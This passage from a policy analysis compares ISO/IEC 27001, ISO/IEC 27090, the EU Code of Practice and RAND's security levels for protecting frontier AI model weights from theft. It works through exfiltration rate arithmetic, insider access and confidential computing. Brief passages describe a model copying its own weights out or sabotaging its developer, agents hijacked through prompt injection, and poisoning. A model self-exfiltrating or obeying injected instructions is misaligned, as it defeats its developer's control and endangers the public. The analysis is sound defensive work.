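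The final text, published in July 2025, has no such minimum. Its term "non-state external threats" could describe a hobbyist with $1,000 or ten professionals with $1 million. RAND's study remains in the Code only as an example of guidance.

The final wording may require more than the draft did in one respect. The draft's SL3 target stopped below the main state classes, but the final Security Goal must cover "other expected threat actors", so a provider that expects a state to attack has to include that state. However, the provider decides which attackers to expect. If it had convinced itself that states were not interested, it could leave them out, at least until the AI Office questioned the omission.

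The AI Office would have some grounds for questioning a security goal aimed only at amateurs. In the recitals of the European Commission's final Code, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, and that the Code should be read in light of its objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. The Code also requires providers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far, and to describe the security they would need at each tier. A provider that expects a much more dangerous model within a year therefore has to say in advance how its defences would change. An ISO/IEC 27001 assessment can include such a forecast, but the standard's clauses on risk don't require one.

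### What developers declare in public

Risk assessments are normally confidential, so outsiders have to look for a developer's assumptions about attackers in other documents, most obviously its safety framework, which describes how the company will manage catastrophic risks from its models. RAND observed in 2024 that these frameworks often define their levels by the threat actors a model should be secure against, but did not yet contain concrete plans for security.

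*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The criteria cover risk management as a whole, so a low score doesn't prove that a company plans for weak attackers. But a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001 depends on some of the same elements, including a definition of how much risk the company will tolerate, and no company scored as much as 25% for that. Thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

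They recommend a form of commitment that would show which attacker a company is planning for. The company would choose a measurable sign that a model is dangerous and a measurable level of security that must be in place when a model shows that sign. It could define the security level by a class of attacker, for example by promising to withstand OC4 before it trains a model that can give substantial help with a biological weapon. A regulator could then ask for evidence that the company is meeting that promise. Many existing commitments are looser and qualify important actions with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

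The scores are based on companies' written frameworks, not their practice, so a company may be better or worse protected than its framework implies. Companies also revise these frameworks, and some commitments have weakened without a clear justification. A regulator would need the version in force when the developer made its risk assessment.

It would also need to compare the two documents, because they may describe different attackers. The framework usually concerns dangerous models, while the ISMS may have been set up to keep a promise to protect customers' data. A company could truthfully tell the public that it is preparing for state hackers and tell its certification body that its main worry is criminals after customer records. The certificate would then support the second statement but provide little evidence for the first.

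### Attackers with AI help

RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money. These measures are less reliable now that attackers can use AI models to do some of the work.

At RAND's 2024 estimate of half a cent per thousand tokens, an OC2 attacker, one professional with $10,000, could buy about two billion tokens. That is roughly 1.5 billion words, more than anyone could write or read in several weeks. This volume would not make up for a lack of skill, and the most capable models may cost more to run. But if a model is good enough to examine software for flaws and write convincing messages to staff, one person could do much of what RAND expected from the ten professionals in OC3.

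A model could narrow only part of the gap between OC3 and the state classes. It could help a criminal group find software flaws that nobody has reported, one of the areas where RAND gave states a large advantage, but it does not provide legal cover, a wiretap inside a telephone company or an armed team. The study marked seven of its attack vectors as likely to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and all five that are specific to AI. It did not mark the discovery of unknown flaws, which now looks like an omission because language models are well suited to searching code for mistakes. Developers can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their own systems first, so the net effect on any one developer is hard to predict.

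AI help may also increase the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 65%. The likelihood of a successful attack can therefore rise even if no individual attacker becomes more skilled, and a developer that reused last year's likelihood rating would miss the increase. ISO/IEC 27001 requires new risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes occur, but the organisation decides the interval and what counts as significant. The Code is stricter about a provider's most capable models, and generally requires the provider to update their safety and security reports at least every six months.

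Insiders are harder to classify. RAND put them in OC3 because it assumed they have good access but much less expertise and fewer resources than an outside group of professionals. An employee using a capable model may have both the access and the expertise. The developer's own AI tools can also act as a kind of insider. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code might show staff information they are not permitted to see. Stelling and colleagues say security controls should also prevent a model from copying itself out of the developer's systems. Such a model has no budget or headcount, so it is unclear where it fits in RAND's definitions.

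The labels "criminal" and "state" are therefore less informative than they were in 2024. A developer writing its risk assessment, or a Security Goal under the Code, would do better to list the attacks it means to withstand, such as exploiting a stock of unreported software flaws, bribing an administrator or hijacking an AI agent with access to the training cluster. An auditor or regulator can check controls against those attacks, whoever carries them out.

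## What the Annex A controls require when the asset is model weights

A developer that has listed the attacks it means to withstand still has to choose controls strong enough to stop them. Annex A covers most of the kinds of control needed to protect model weights, including an inventory, access rights, encryption and staff screening. But it mostly leaves the developer to decide how strong each control should be, and a theft that takes half an hour against a weak version of a control can take half a year against a strong one.

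### How a control gets into the Statement of Applicability

Clause 6.1.3 requires the developer to start from its own risk assessment and then compare its controls with Annex A. The SecAware blog post *The dreaded Statement of Applicability (LONG)* (2022), which discusses the 2013 edition of the clause, says that an organisation cannot adopt a generic set of controls just because somebody recommended them, even if they appear in Annex A. *ISO 27001 the 14 control sets of Annex A explained*, a guide from the compliance company GRC Solutions, gives the same order and says not to treat the annex "as gospel".

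The Statement of Applicability must list the necessary controls from Annex A and any others that the developer designed itself or took from elsewhere. Some commercial guides, such as ISMS.online's *What is Annex A, and what has changed?*, describe it more narrowly as a list of the Annex A controls an organisation will implement.

Suppose a developer's risk assessment lists bulk copying of weights from its servers as risk 14. Part of its Statement of Applicability might then look like this.

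| Control | Included | Reason | In place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Yes | Risk 14 | Yes |
| 8.24 Use of cryptography | Yes | Risk 14 | Yes |
| 8.30 Outsourced development | No | No outside firm writes software for the developer | – |
| Developer's own control: cap on data leaving the weight servers | Yes | Risk 14 | Planned |

The first two lines show that the developer considers these controls necessary and has put something in place, but not what it has put in place. The clause doesn't require the Statement to describe how controls are implemented, although a textbook chapter, Packt's *Case study #2*, describes the Statement as defining both which controls an organisation implements and how. A careful organisation may well add a column for the "how", or a link to its internal procedures.

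High Table's consultancy guide *How to write an ISO 27001 Statement of Applicability* says that an organisation can get certified with very few Annex A controls, and that the Statement is the document outsiders request most often after the certificate. OpenAI lists an "ISO SoA" among the documents on its trust portal. A frontier developer could hardly justify excluding access control or encryption, so for a reader of its Statement, weak controls are a bigger concern than missing ones.

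### Annex A beside two more specific lists

Appendix 4 of the EU's Code of Practice, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy on a non-profit organisation's website, lists the measures a signatory should take to meet its Security Goal. Each item pairs an objective with a way of achieving it. Appendix 4.1 covers the general security of the company, 4.2 the weights themselves, 4.3 the software and people with access to them, and 4.4 insiders. (Appendix 4.5 is about checking that the measures work.)

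RAND's study has a longer list, with benchmark measures for each of its five security levels. Experts estimated that these were the minimum for each level, and every level includes the measures of those below it. The benchmarks are meant for calibration, so a developer can reach a level by other means.

The table compares ten items from these lists with Annex A. "Met" means a developer who implements the Annex A control in an ordinary way will also have done what the Code describes. "Strong version only" means the Code's measure would satisfy the control, but so would something weaker. "Absent" means Annex A has no control specifically for that purpose. The Code has no specific measure for suppliers, so that row compares Annex A with RAND's list.

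| Annex A control | Code of Practice, Appendices 4.1 to 4.4 | RAND's measures | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 Inventory of assets | Secure registry of every device and location that stores weights | SL3: a few centrally managed locations, and staff cannot make extra copies. SL4: physically separate, protected machines. SL5: a completely isolated network or special tamperproof devices | Strong version only |
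| 5.18 Access rights | Access only for required people and software, with multi-factor authentication and a check at least every six months | SL3: up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with capped output, 50 may work with them in an isolated network, and 20 may copy them | Strong version only |
| 8.2 Privileged access rights | A limited number of people with access outside the hardened interfaces | SL3: two people approve each change to sensitive code. SL4: a waiting period, such as 24 hours, before changes to the weight interface. SL5: nobody works with the system alone | Strong version only |
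| 6.1 Screening | Background checks on employees and contractors who have or might get access to weights | SL3: checks on all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those with access. SL4: a programme like the one for US nuclear weapons personnel | Met |
| 7.2 Physical entry | Entry for required personnel only, with regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices | SL3: two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path. SL4: no phones or laptops near the machines. SL5: multiple armed guards | Strong version only |
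| 8.12 Data leakage prevention | Hardened interfaces, using methods such as output rate limits | SL3: as one option, an output cap such as 1% of the weights a year. SL4: a hardware cap, such as 5% a year. SL5: no more than 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network | Strong version only |
| 8.24 Use of cryptography | At least 256-bit encryption, keys on a Trusted Platform Module, decryption only to non-persistent memory | SL4: keys that never leave a protected area of the processor. SL5: no way to recover a lost key | Strong version only |
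| 8.16 Monitoring activities | Alerts when somebody copies weights to an unmanaged device | SL3: automatic detection of anomalies, plus manual sampling. SL4: logs that the hardware prevents anyone from editing | Strong version only |
| 5.19 to 5.23 Suppliers and cloud services | No specific measure | SL3: no third-party service has access to weights. SL5: software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source | Strong version only |
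| No specific control | Confidential computing for weights in use, and sandboxes against a model copying itself out | SL4: confidential computing. SL5: devices that run the model but cannot output its weights | Absent |

The marks are judgements, and an auditor might dispute some of them. For example, physical entry is not marked as met because the Code requires regular searches for hidden devices as well as restricted access, and an ordinary door policy doesn't include such searches. Screening is the one clear match with the Code, because Annex A also calls for background checks. Meeting the Annex A screening control would not automatically meet RAND's SL3, where the developer screens people with access again every six months.

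Annex A covers the general measures in Appendix 4.1 better than the table suggests. Many certified companies already have multi-factor authentication, email filtering, rules for removable media and regular software updates. Annex A includes controls on authentication, malware, storage media and technical vulnerabilities, so a developer would probably cover these measures through ordinary security work. The larger differences are in the measures designed around weights.

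### Finding every copy and limiting who can read it

An asset inventory might contain a single line reading "model weights, owner: head of research". The Code's registry must list every device and location where weights are stored. If a researcher copies a checkpoint to another server for an experiment, the registry becomes out of date even though the inventory line is still accurate.

RAND treats control over copies of the weights as part of the difference between SL2 and SL3. SL2 allows untracked copies on the company's internal network, as long as the security requirements apply to all of them. At SL3, the developer keeps the weights in a few managed locations, and staff cannot freely make more copies.

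Access rights vary just as widely. A developer can write an access policy, follow it and remove people who leave, yet still let every researcher read the weight file. At SL3, RAND limits the ability to copy the weights to 20 people. Some of the experts it interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless very few people are authorised to access them, perhaps in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. An auditor who wanted to hold the developer to a specific number would have trouble finding one that experts agree on.

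It may matter more what people can do with their access. RAND's SL3 benchmark rules out direct reading of the weights except in an isolated environment, and offers three ways to work with them:

- Researchers use functions that the security team has reviewed, such as one that takes text in and returns only the model's answer.
- They run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can come out.
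- They work freely with the weights on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave.

Reviewing the functions is hard because one that looks harmless can still expose the weights. If a function returns the weight at a given position in the file, a program can call it for every position and rebuild the file. In another example, from RAND, an engineer who chooses the formula that scores the model's output can use the returned scores to work out the weights.

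RAND acknowledges that many existing ways of working, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work internally, satisfy none of the three options because they give full access to the weights. A developer that adopted the strong version of this control would therefore have to rebuild some of its research tools. ISO/IEC 27001 also allows a developer that thinks insider theft unlikely to decide that a list of authorised users is enough.

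### Encryption and what happens after decryption

Control 8.24 covers rules for using cryptography and managing keys. The Code specifies encryption with at least 256-bit security and keys stored on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that holds keys so that software on the machine cannot easily copy them. The 256-bit requirement is the easier one to meet, since RAND already expects it at SL2. Where the developer keeps the keys matters more, because a thief who gets both the encrypted file and its key can read the weights.

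Under the Code, the provider should also decrypt weights only for legitimate use, and only to non-persistent memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. This stops readable copies from accumulating on disks. A developer could have sound general rules for encryption and still miss this objective if its servers write decrypted weights to a temporary folder.

Even then, the processor needs decrypted weights to run the model, so someone who controls the machine may be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by having the processor set aside a protected area that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. The processor can also attest, or prove to another computer, which code is running in that area.

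Turning this feature on would not be enough. At SL4, RAND recommends that the encryption key be generated inside the protected area and never leave it, and that only code approved and audited in advance may run there. That code must output only the model's response. Without the last condition, a program inside the protected area could decrypt the weights and send them out.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step for protecting weights. In mid-2024, however, RAND described it as not yet ready for production use, and the versions available on graphics processors, the chips that run most large models, did not protect against physical attacks. SL5 goes further, with tamperproof devices that could run and fine-tune a model but not output its weights, though RAND knew of no such device.

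Annex A has no control specifically for data in use. A developer could interpret control 8.24 broadly enough to cover confidential computing, or add confidential computing to the Statement of Applicability as a separate control, but a developer that did neither could still have a complete Statement.

Annex A also doesn't require sandboxes for models. Appendix 4.4 of the Code treats the model itself as an insider that might copy its own weights out or sabotage the developer's work. The provider is supposed to run models inside sandboxes, such as virtual machines, so that code a model writes cannot reach the rest of the company's systems. A developer could build a sandbox using Annex A's controls for separating networks and for keeping development apart from production. But a developer that separates its networks to keep out human intruders may still give an AI agent a login that works on both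 sides.

### Two terabytes over two connections

Control 8.12, data leakage prevention, was new in the 2022 edition and seems the most directly relevant to the theft of weights. It calls for measures to prevent leaks from systems that handle sensitive information.

Suppose two developers each store two terabytes of model weights. The first developer's weight server has an outside connection of 10 gigabits per second, and software checks outgoing traffic for suspicious transfers. The second developer has physically limited all traffic leaving its weight server to 1 megabit per second. An intruder who gets past the first developer's software could copy all the weights in about 27 minutes. Copying them from the second developer's server would take about 185 days.

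A thief may not need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, which would shrink a file with 16 bits per weight to a quarter of its size. In some models, a portion of the weights might also be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful data is at most a tenth the size of the file.

| What the thief copies | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
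|---|---|---|
| The whole file, 2 terabytes | 27 minutes | 185 days |
| A 4-bit version, 500 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 46 days |
| A tenth of the file, 200 gigabytes | Under 3 minutes | 19 days |

The transfer time matters because somebody has to notice the theft and stop it. If a security team takes an hour to respond to an alert, the fast connection could have carried 4.5 terabytes, more than twice the size of the file, while the slow one would have carried 450 megabytes, about 0.02% of it. The developer with the slow connection could miss several alerts and still prevent most of the loss.

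Control 8.12 does not distinguish between these two designs. Both developers have taken measures against leaks, so both can write "yes" in their Statements. A good auditor might ask the first developer how quickly it would detect a bulk transfer and how much data would have left by then. But the control sets no maximum for either, so the auditor would have to argue from the developer's own risk assessment.

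Even the slow connection, at 1 megabit a second, is too fast for RAND's SL4, which suggests using hardware to limit total transfers across all connections to about 5% of the weights a year. For a two-terabyte file, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or roughly 25 kilobits a second, and copying the whole file would take 20 years. The slow connection is 40 times faster than that and could carry the file almost twice in a year.

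RAND's SL3 figures are harder to interpret. For servers where researchers run their own code, RAND gives the example of a total limit below 1% of the weights a year, which would be 20 gigabytes here. But it also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. Fifty full quotas would add up to 600 gigabytes a year, or 30% of the file. A thief would need almost 17 years to take 200 gigabytes through one account, but only four months through all 50. A developer adopting these figures would have to decide whether it was worried about one dishonest researcher or an attacker who had taken over the whole research team's accounts.

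The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month would also let out more of a two-terabyte model than the 5% suggested for SL4. SL5 protection comes mainly from isolating the network from the outside world and having several people review and approve every transfer.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical: some thought they were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would greatly harm it. Their practicality depends partly on where the developer applies the limit. At about six characters a word, 25 kilobits a second is roughly 500 words a second. That might be tolerable for a single machine answering customers, but it would be far too little for a whole data centre sharing one limited connection. RAND allows a protected system to be as small as one device or as large as a data centre, and says that setting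 the threshold accurately will require more research.

A limit on network output does not stop a thief from carrying out a disk. The developer also sometimes has to move the full weights quickly, for example to open a new data centre. RAND would allow this if several people, including a senior executive, approved each copy, but an attacker could still try to exploit that process. The developer would therefore need strong physical and approval controls as well as the network limit.

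### Why the wording is generic

Annex A has to work for organisations as different as a bank, a hospital and a software company. A hospital sends large medical scans every day, so a limit of 25 kilobits a second would make its work impossible. Even within one AI company, the right limit for the weight server would be unworkable on the office network. Generic wording lets each organisation choose measures that suit its systems, and the requirement to start from its own risks should keep it from buying controls it doesn't need.

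Specific requirements also become outdated. Nine years passed between the 2013 and 2022 editions of ISO/IEC 27001, and nobody drafting the earlier one could have set sensible limits for today's AI models. RAND warns that its own rate limits may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, because a thief could then copy a useful model over a slow connection. It also expects AI-specific measures to change rapidly. A control that only requires effective protection against leaks could still apply after engineers replace today's methods.

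A developer that wants more detailed controls can find them in other catalogues. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* maps the standard's clauses to SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from NIST. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the measures in another NIST publication, SP 800-171, and its SL4 benchmark uses those in FedRAMP High, a set of US government requirements for cloud services. ISO/IEC 27001 allows a developer to add controls from any of these sources to its Statement of Applicability.

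These are good reasons to write a general standard in general terms, but those terms let two developers conform while protecting their weights to very different levels. One might store its weights with an ordinary cloud provider, encrypt them with 128-bit keys, log access and let its whole research team read the file. The other might keep its weights on physically separate machines, limit output in hardware, use confidential computing and make staff wait a day before changing code that can access the weights. If each developer's other measures were about as strong as these, the first would be close to SL1 and the second close to SL4.

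Both developers could mark access rights, cryptography, monitoring and data leakage prevention as necessary and in place. But the first system would probably stop only amateurs, while the second would probably stop most standard state operations. This difference of three security levels wouldn't have to appear in either Statement.

A developer can make its commitment much clearer by writing its own specific control, such as "no weight server may send out more than 25 kilobits a second". An auditor could then check the claim by measuring the connection. ISO/IEC 27001 allows controls this specific but does not require them.

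### Where the Code is flexible too

The Code is more specific than Annex A, but the only numerical minimums in Appendices 4.1 to 4.4 are 256-bit encryption and a check of access permissions every six months. The appendices set no numerical limit on how many people may have access to the weights or how much data may leave a server.

The words "as appropriate" qualify two important measures. One is confidential computing, which a provider might argue is not yet appropriate for its inference servers because suitable hardware is scarce or slows the model down. The other is encryption, where the wording is oddly contradictory because providers should ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". A strict reader would take "always" to rule out exceptions, but a provider that stores weights unencrypted would presumably cite "as appropriate" to justify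 it.

Other terms are implicitly flexible. Appendix 4.1 calls for a "zero trust architecture", a design in which the network doesn't trust a user or device merely because it is inside. RAND measures this against a US government model with four maturity grades, assigning the lowest to SL1 and the highest to SL4. The Code doesn't specify a grade, so the same phrase could describe four different security levels. It also gives output rate limiting as an example of a method but doesn't specify a rate.

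The stated objectives rule out some of the weaker readings. A provider would struggle to claim that limiting its weight server to 10 gigabits per second reduced the risk of exfiltration, because a thief could still copy all the weights in 27 minutes. The provider's measures must also meet the Security Goal, so a weak form of zero trust would be hard to defend if the provider had named a foreign intelligence service among its expected attackers.

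Some of RAND's most demanding recommendations are missing from both Annex A and these appendices. One is independent security layers, each of which should keep the weights safe even if all the others fail. RAND recommends two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because capable attackers are likely to know of software flaws that the defenders have not found. A provider could implement every measure in Appendices 4.1 to 4.4 and still have a single flaw that gives an attacker access to the weights.

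## What ISO/IEC 27090 adds for AI systems

Annex A is generic by design, so a developer has to look elsewhere for advice on protecting AI models. An obvious source is ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on attacks against AI systems that ISO and IEC published on 14 October 2026. It covers model theft, but it gives advice rather than requirements, and much of that advice concerns attacks that do not involve taking the weight file.

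### The attacks it covers

According to its scope text, the standard covers only threats "specific to" AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2026). It is meant to provide information on the consequences of those threats and on how to detect and mitigate them throughout a system's life cycle. The standard is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI, so its advice has to suit a hospital with a diagnostic tool as well as a frontier developer.

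ISO sells the full text of the standard. The most detailed free description is *ISO/IEC 27090* by IsecT, a company that runs a website on the ISO/IEC 27000 standards. Clause 5 covers how ordinary information security applies to AI systems, clause 6 how an attacker can compromise them, and clause 7 the mitigations and how they interact. Annex A, which is separate from the control list in Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001, maps attacks to life-cycle stages and assets. Annex B covers AI-specific versions of conventional attacks, and Annex C covers federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

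According to IsecT, the standard gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen threats. They include:

- poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data or alters the model itself
- evasion, in which a carefully made input causes the model to err, as when stickers on a stop sign confuse a self-driving car
- membership inference and model inversion, which reveal whether a record was in the training data or reconstruct parts of that data
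- model stealing
- prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains an attacker's instructions

Of the threats ISO/IEC 27090 covers, only model stealing directly concerns taking the model, but the advice on some of the others could also help protect weights. Anyone who can overwrite a stored model can often read it too, so restricting access guards against both poisoning and theft. Defences against prompt injection matter if a developer lets AI agents work on systems that hold weights, because an attacker could try to use such an agent to steal them.

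### Copying the file and imitating the model

"Model theft" can mean breaking into a system and copying the weight file. It can also mean imitating the model without access to the file, by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the questions and answers to behave similarly.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, treats these attacks separately. Its *Input threats* covers imitation, which it calls "model exfiltration", although exfiltration usually means copying the weights themselves. *Development-time threats* covers copying weights from the systems where engineers build a model, and *Runtime conventional security threats* covers copying them from the systems where customers use it.

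| | Copying the weight file | Imitating the model |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | Access to a system that holds the weights | Access to the model's answers, and computing power to train another model |
| What the attacker gets | An exact copy | An approximation |
| Main measures OWASP lists | Access control, encryption, segregated storage, confidential computing | Limits on the rate of queries, monitoring for suspicious use, fewer people with access |

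A developer needs different defences against theft of the weight file and imitation of the model through its answers. An imitator who wants a billion tokens of answers, at about four characters per token, needs 4 gigabytes of text, or 0.2% of a two-terabyte weight file. If hardware limited outgoing data to 25 kilobits a second, a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole file, but the imitator could collect all the answers in about 15 days. A limit on each customer's queries would not slow down an administrator who copies the file from the server.

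Imitation can also endanger the public. According to OWASP, Anthropic claimed in February 2026 that competitors could use it to create models without the original's protections against harmful content. Imitation is hard to prevent if customers are allowed to use a model intensively, because heavy and varied use can be innocent. Even a developer that prevented it completely would still have to stop people from copying the weights file.

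### How far the standard deals with file theft

The free descriptions of ISO/IEC 27090 don't show which kind of theft gets more attention. IsecT describes "model stealing" as the theft of intellectual property in a trained system, including the model, its training data and its prompts, which is broad enough to cover both kinds. However, OWASP uses "model stealing attack" as another name for imitation.

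The scope also suggests a focus on imitation, which works only on a system that gives answers, whereas model weights can be copied like any other file. ISO's abstract, which IsecT reproduces, mentions model theft but adds that established cybersecurity practices remain essential. The standard may therefore cover file theft mainly in Annex B and leave much of the detail to general security standards.

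*prEN 18282* (2026), a related draft from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, has a similar scope. Its definition of confidentiality attacks on AI systems includes the extraction of model parameters, but according to a note, such attacks exploit observable outputs, responses or interfaces. It leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. *prEN 18282* takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, though it may not have followed that draft on theft.

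OWASP's guides are the best free indication of which mitigations ISO/IEC 27090 might recommend. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* says that the organisation contributed 70 pages to the standard and that the founder of its AI project, Rob van der Veer, works on it. The April 2025 draft had only 46 pages (ISO/IEC, 2025), so the committee almost certainly did not use all of OWASP's material unchanged.

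For the development environment, OWASP recommends encrypting model parameters, limiting access to people who need it, screening development staff and keeping parameters in separate areas. It also suggests confidential computing to hide parameters from engineers, even during use. OWASP lists this measure as "not covered yet" in ISO/IEC standards, although that remark may predate the publication of ISO/IEC 27090.

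OWASP also explains that ordinary security habits can fail for AI systems because engineers need real data and produce the weights in the development environment. In most software companies, the sensitive data is in the live system, and developers work with made-up test data. An AI company that reserved its best protection for the live system could therefore leave the weights, its most valuable file, less protected. OWASP considers the Annex A control on separating development from production only a partial solution, and recommends further separation within the development environment.

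For live systems, OWASP again recommends access control and encryption, along with a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor on which confidential computing relies. It also covers side-channel attacks, in which an attacker learns about a model from its response times, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. Random delays and physical shielding can make these attacks harder. Another measure, storing the model in a deliberately confusing form, might delay a thief but would not stop them from taking the file.

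Some of this is more specific than Annex A and would be useful to a developer that had never considered side channels. But OWASP's guidance on file theft doesn't limit how many people can read the weights or how much data can leave a server. Those limits were the largest differences between a weak and a strong version of the Annex A controls. If the committee followed OWASP closely, its standard doesn't set them either.

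### Whether it leaves out insiders

IsecT mainly criticizes the standard for largely disregarding insider threats and accidents such as design flaws and power failures. Its *AI security standard 27090* makes a similar complaint about the final draft, calling these risks "underrepresented". Neglecting insider threats would be a serious omission for weights, because an employee may already have the access that an outsider would spend months trying to get.

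The passage IsecT quotes from the draft supports only part of its criticism. The passage is the opening of clause 5, according to which attacks can occur throughout the AI system life cycle. It supports the point about accidents, since a power failure is not an attack. But an engineer who copies the weights onto a disk is attacking the system, and neither the quoted words nor the official scope excludes insiders.

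OWASP's material lists insider access as a way to steal a model from the development environment, so the committee had at least one source on the problem. The standard may mention insiders without covering them separately, which would be consistent with IsecT's description. In that case, its advice on restricting access would still help against employees, but a developer would need other guidance on background checks, bribery and staff who approve each other's requests. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires the Security Goal to cover insider threats.

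### Guidance and requirements

Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, which an organisation must meet to conform, and "should" marks a recommendation, which it may decline. For example, an auditor who found an unencrypted copy of a model's weights could record a failure if the standard said that developers "shall" encrypt stored weights, but not if it said "should".

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for a management system, so a certification body can check whether an organisation meets them. Organisations cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 27090 because it contains only guidance. A developer that announces it "follows ISO/IEC 27090" could have done anything from reading the standard to adopting every recommendation.

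The title of ISO/IEC 27090 has caused some confusion about whether the standard imposes obligations. The 2025 draft's subtitle began with "Guidance for addressing" (ISO/IEC, 2025), but the published version omits "Guidance for". The standard remains advisory. Its scope is still limited to providing information and descriptions, and ISO still describes it as guidance in the abstract.

The European draft prEN 18282 is an example of a standard that sets requirements. It has clauses on testing, acceptance criteria and documentation. A provider that cannot reasonably use a technique may substitute another only if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. However, CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft for high-risk AI systems under Article 15(5) of the AI Act, whereas the duty to protect frontier models is in Article 55. The draft also does not cover ordinary protection of the machines that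 hold weights.

### How guidance can enter an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

A developer can still bring ISO/IEC 27090 into its certified ISMS, most simply through the risk assessment. It could go through the standard's map of attacks and assets and check that its own list of risks includes threats such as the theft of a checkpoint during training. OWASP says that ISO/IEC 27001 doesn't explicitly cover the security of AI development environments but can protect them if the organisation adds model parameters to its asset list. An auditor could also use the new standard to question an assessment that omitted model theft, since it would be hard to call such a theft unrealistic once ISO had published advice on it.

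This only gets the risk onto the list, and the developer could still accept it.

Adding a control to the Statement of Applicability has more effect. Suppose the developer writes that its servers decrypt frontier weights only inside a trusted execution environment. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to carry out its own risk treatment plan, so the auditor can ask for evidence that the servers work this way. Adopting a recommendation as a necessary control therefore makes it a requirement that the developer can fail to meet. The developer can also remove the control later if a new risk assessment supports the change, and an outsider who sees only the certificate would not know.

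Cloud companies can show more visibly that an audit considered additional controls. ISO/IEC 27017 gives guidance on security controls for cloud services, and ISO/IEC 27018 covers personal data that a public cloud company processes for its customers. A company uses these standards alongside ISO/IEC 27001 by including their controls in its Statement of Applicability. The auditor examines them with the rest of the ISMS, and the certification body names the extra standard on the certificate or issues a companion certificate. Customers can then see that the audit considered a known set of cloud controls, although they may still need the Statement to see which ones the company excluded.

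Certification bodies could try something similar with ISO/IEC 27090, but it would be harder. ISO/IEC 27017 follows the order of the general control catalogue, and its 2015 edition adds seven numbered cloud controls. According to IsecT, ISO/IEC 27090 gives advice arranged by threat. Someone would first have to turn that advice into a list of controls an auditor could check, and two certification bodies might produce different lists.

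ISO has rules for adapting ISO/IEC 27001 to particular fields. ISO's *Taking information security management to another level with a new standard* (2016) announced a standard for this purpose and gave finance, transport and healthcare as examples. *Safe, secure and private, whatever your business*, from the Estonian standards body EVS, reports a revision of that standard, numbered ISO/IEC 27009. A committee could use these rules to write a control set for frontier AI developers, and a sector scheme could make that set compulsory. ISO/IEC 27090 could supply some of the content, but the committee would have to add the missing strengths and limits.

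### What ISO/IEC 42001 adds on weights

Some developers also hold a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for managing AI responsibly. Like ISO/IEC 27001, it has its own scope, controls and audits. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, in January 2025. The announcement doesn't mention model weights. It describes the certificate as confirming a framework for identifying and reducing risks from the company's AI systems, with policies for secure development, testing, transparency and assigned responsibilities.

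ISO/IEC 42001 could help a developer decide whose losses to count, because it requires an organisation to assess the consequences of its AI systems, and of their foreseeable misuse, for individuals and societies. A developer could reasonably treat misuse by someone who steals the weights as foreseeable and include those consequences in its ISO/IEC 27001 risk assessment. Its ISO/IEC 42001 scope may also include models that its ISO/IEC 27001 scope describes only in terms of products, as OpenAI's published scopes suggest.

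The standard offers much less on preventing theft. OWASP finds that the standard's guidance only briefly mentions security risks to data during development. *使用による脅威* ("Threats through use"), a copy of an older OWASP guide on a Japanese site, says that ISO/IEC 42001 covers the monitoring of AI systems, but only in general terms. A regulator could therefore learn from this certificate that a developer has a process for considering harm to the public, but little about who can copy the weights.

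### The attacker is still the developer's choice

ISO/IEC 27090 gives a developer's staff a common list of attacks to work through and makes some omissions harder to excuse. A developer can no longer plausibly claim that no international security standard mentions model theft. But the standard doesn't change the scope of a developer's ISMS, and it is unlikely to change how a developer values harm to outsiders. IsecT notes that the standard addresses threats of concern to the owner of an AI system, rather than threats to third parties.

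The standard also does not seem to specify how strong an attacker the defences must stop. IsecT describes the assumed adversaries as "motivated and capable", which fits a lone professional as well as a state agency. Neither the official scope nor the published outline sorts attackers by resources, the way RAND's classes do. The European draft has a clause on assumptions about attackers' knowledge, which in tests of AI models usually means whether they can see the model's internal workings or only its answers. This does not measure their resources, since a student may know a model's architecture well but be unable to bribe an administrator or tap a cable.

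Two developers could therefore follow the same advice to encrypt weights and restrict access, one to defend against criminals and the other to defend against a foreign intelligence service. Both could truthfully cite ISO/IEC 27090 in their Statements of Applicability.

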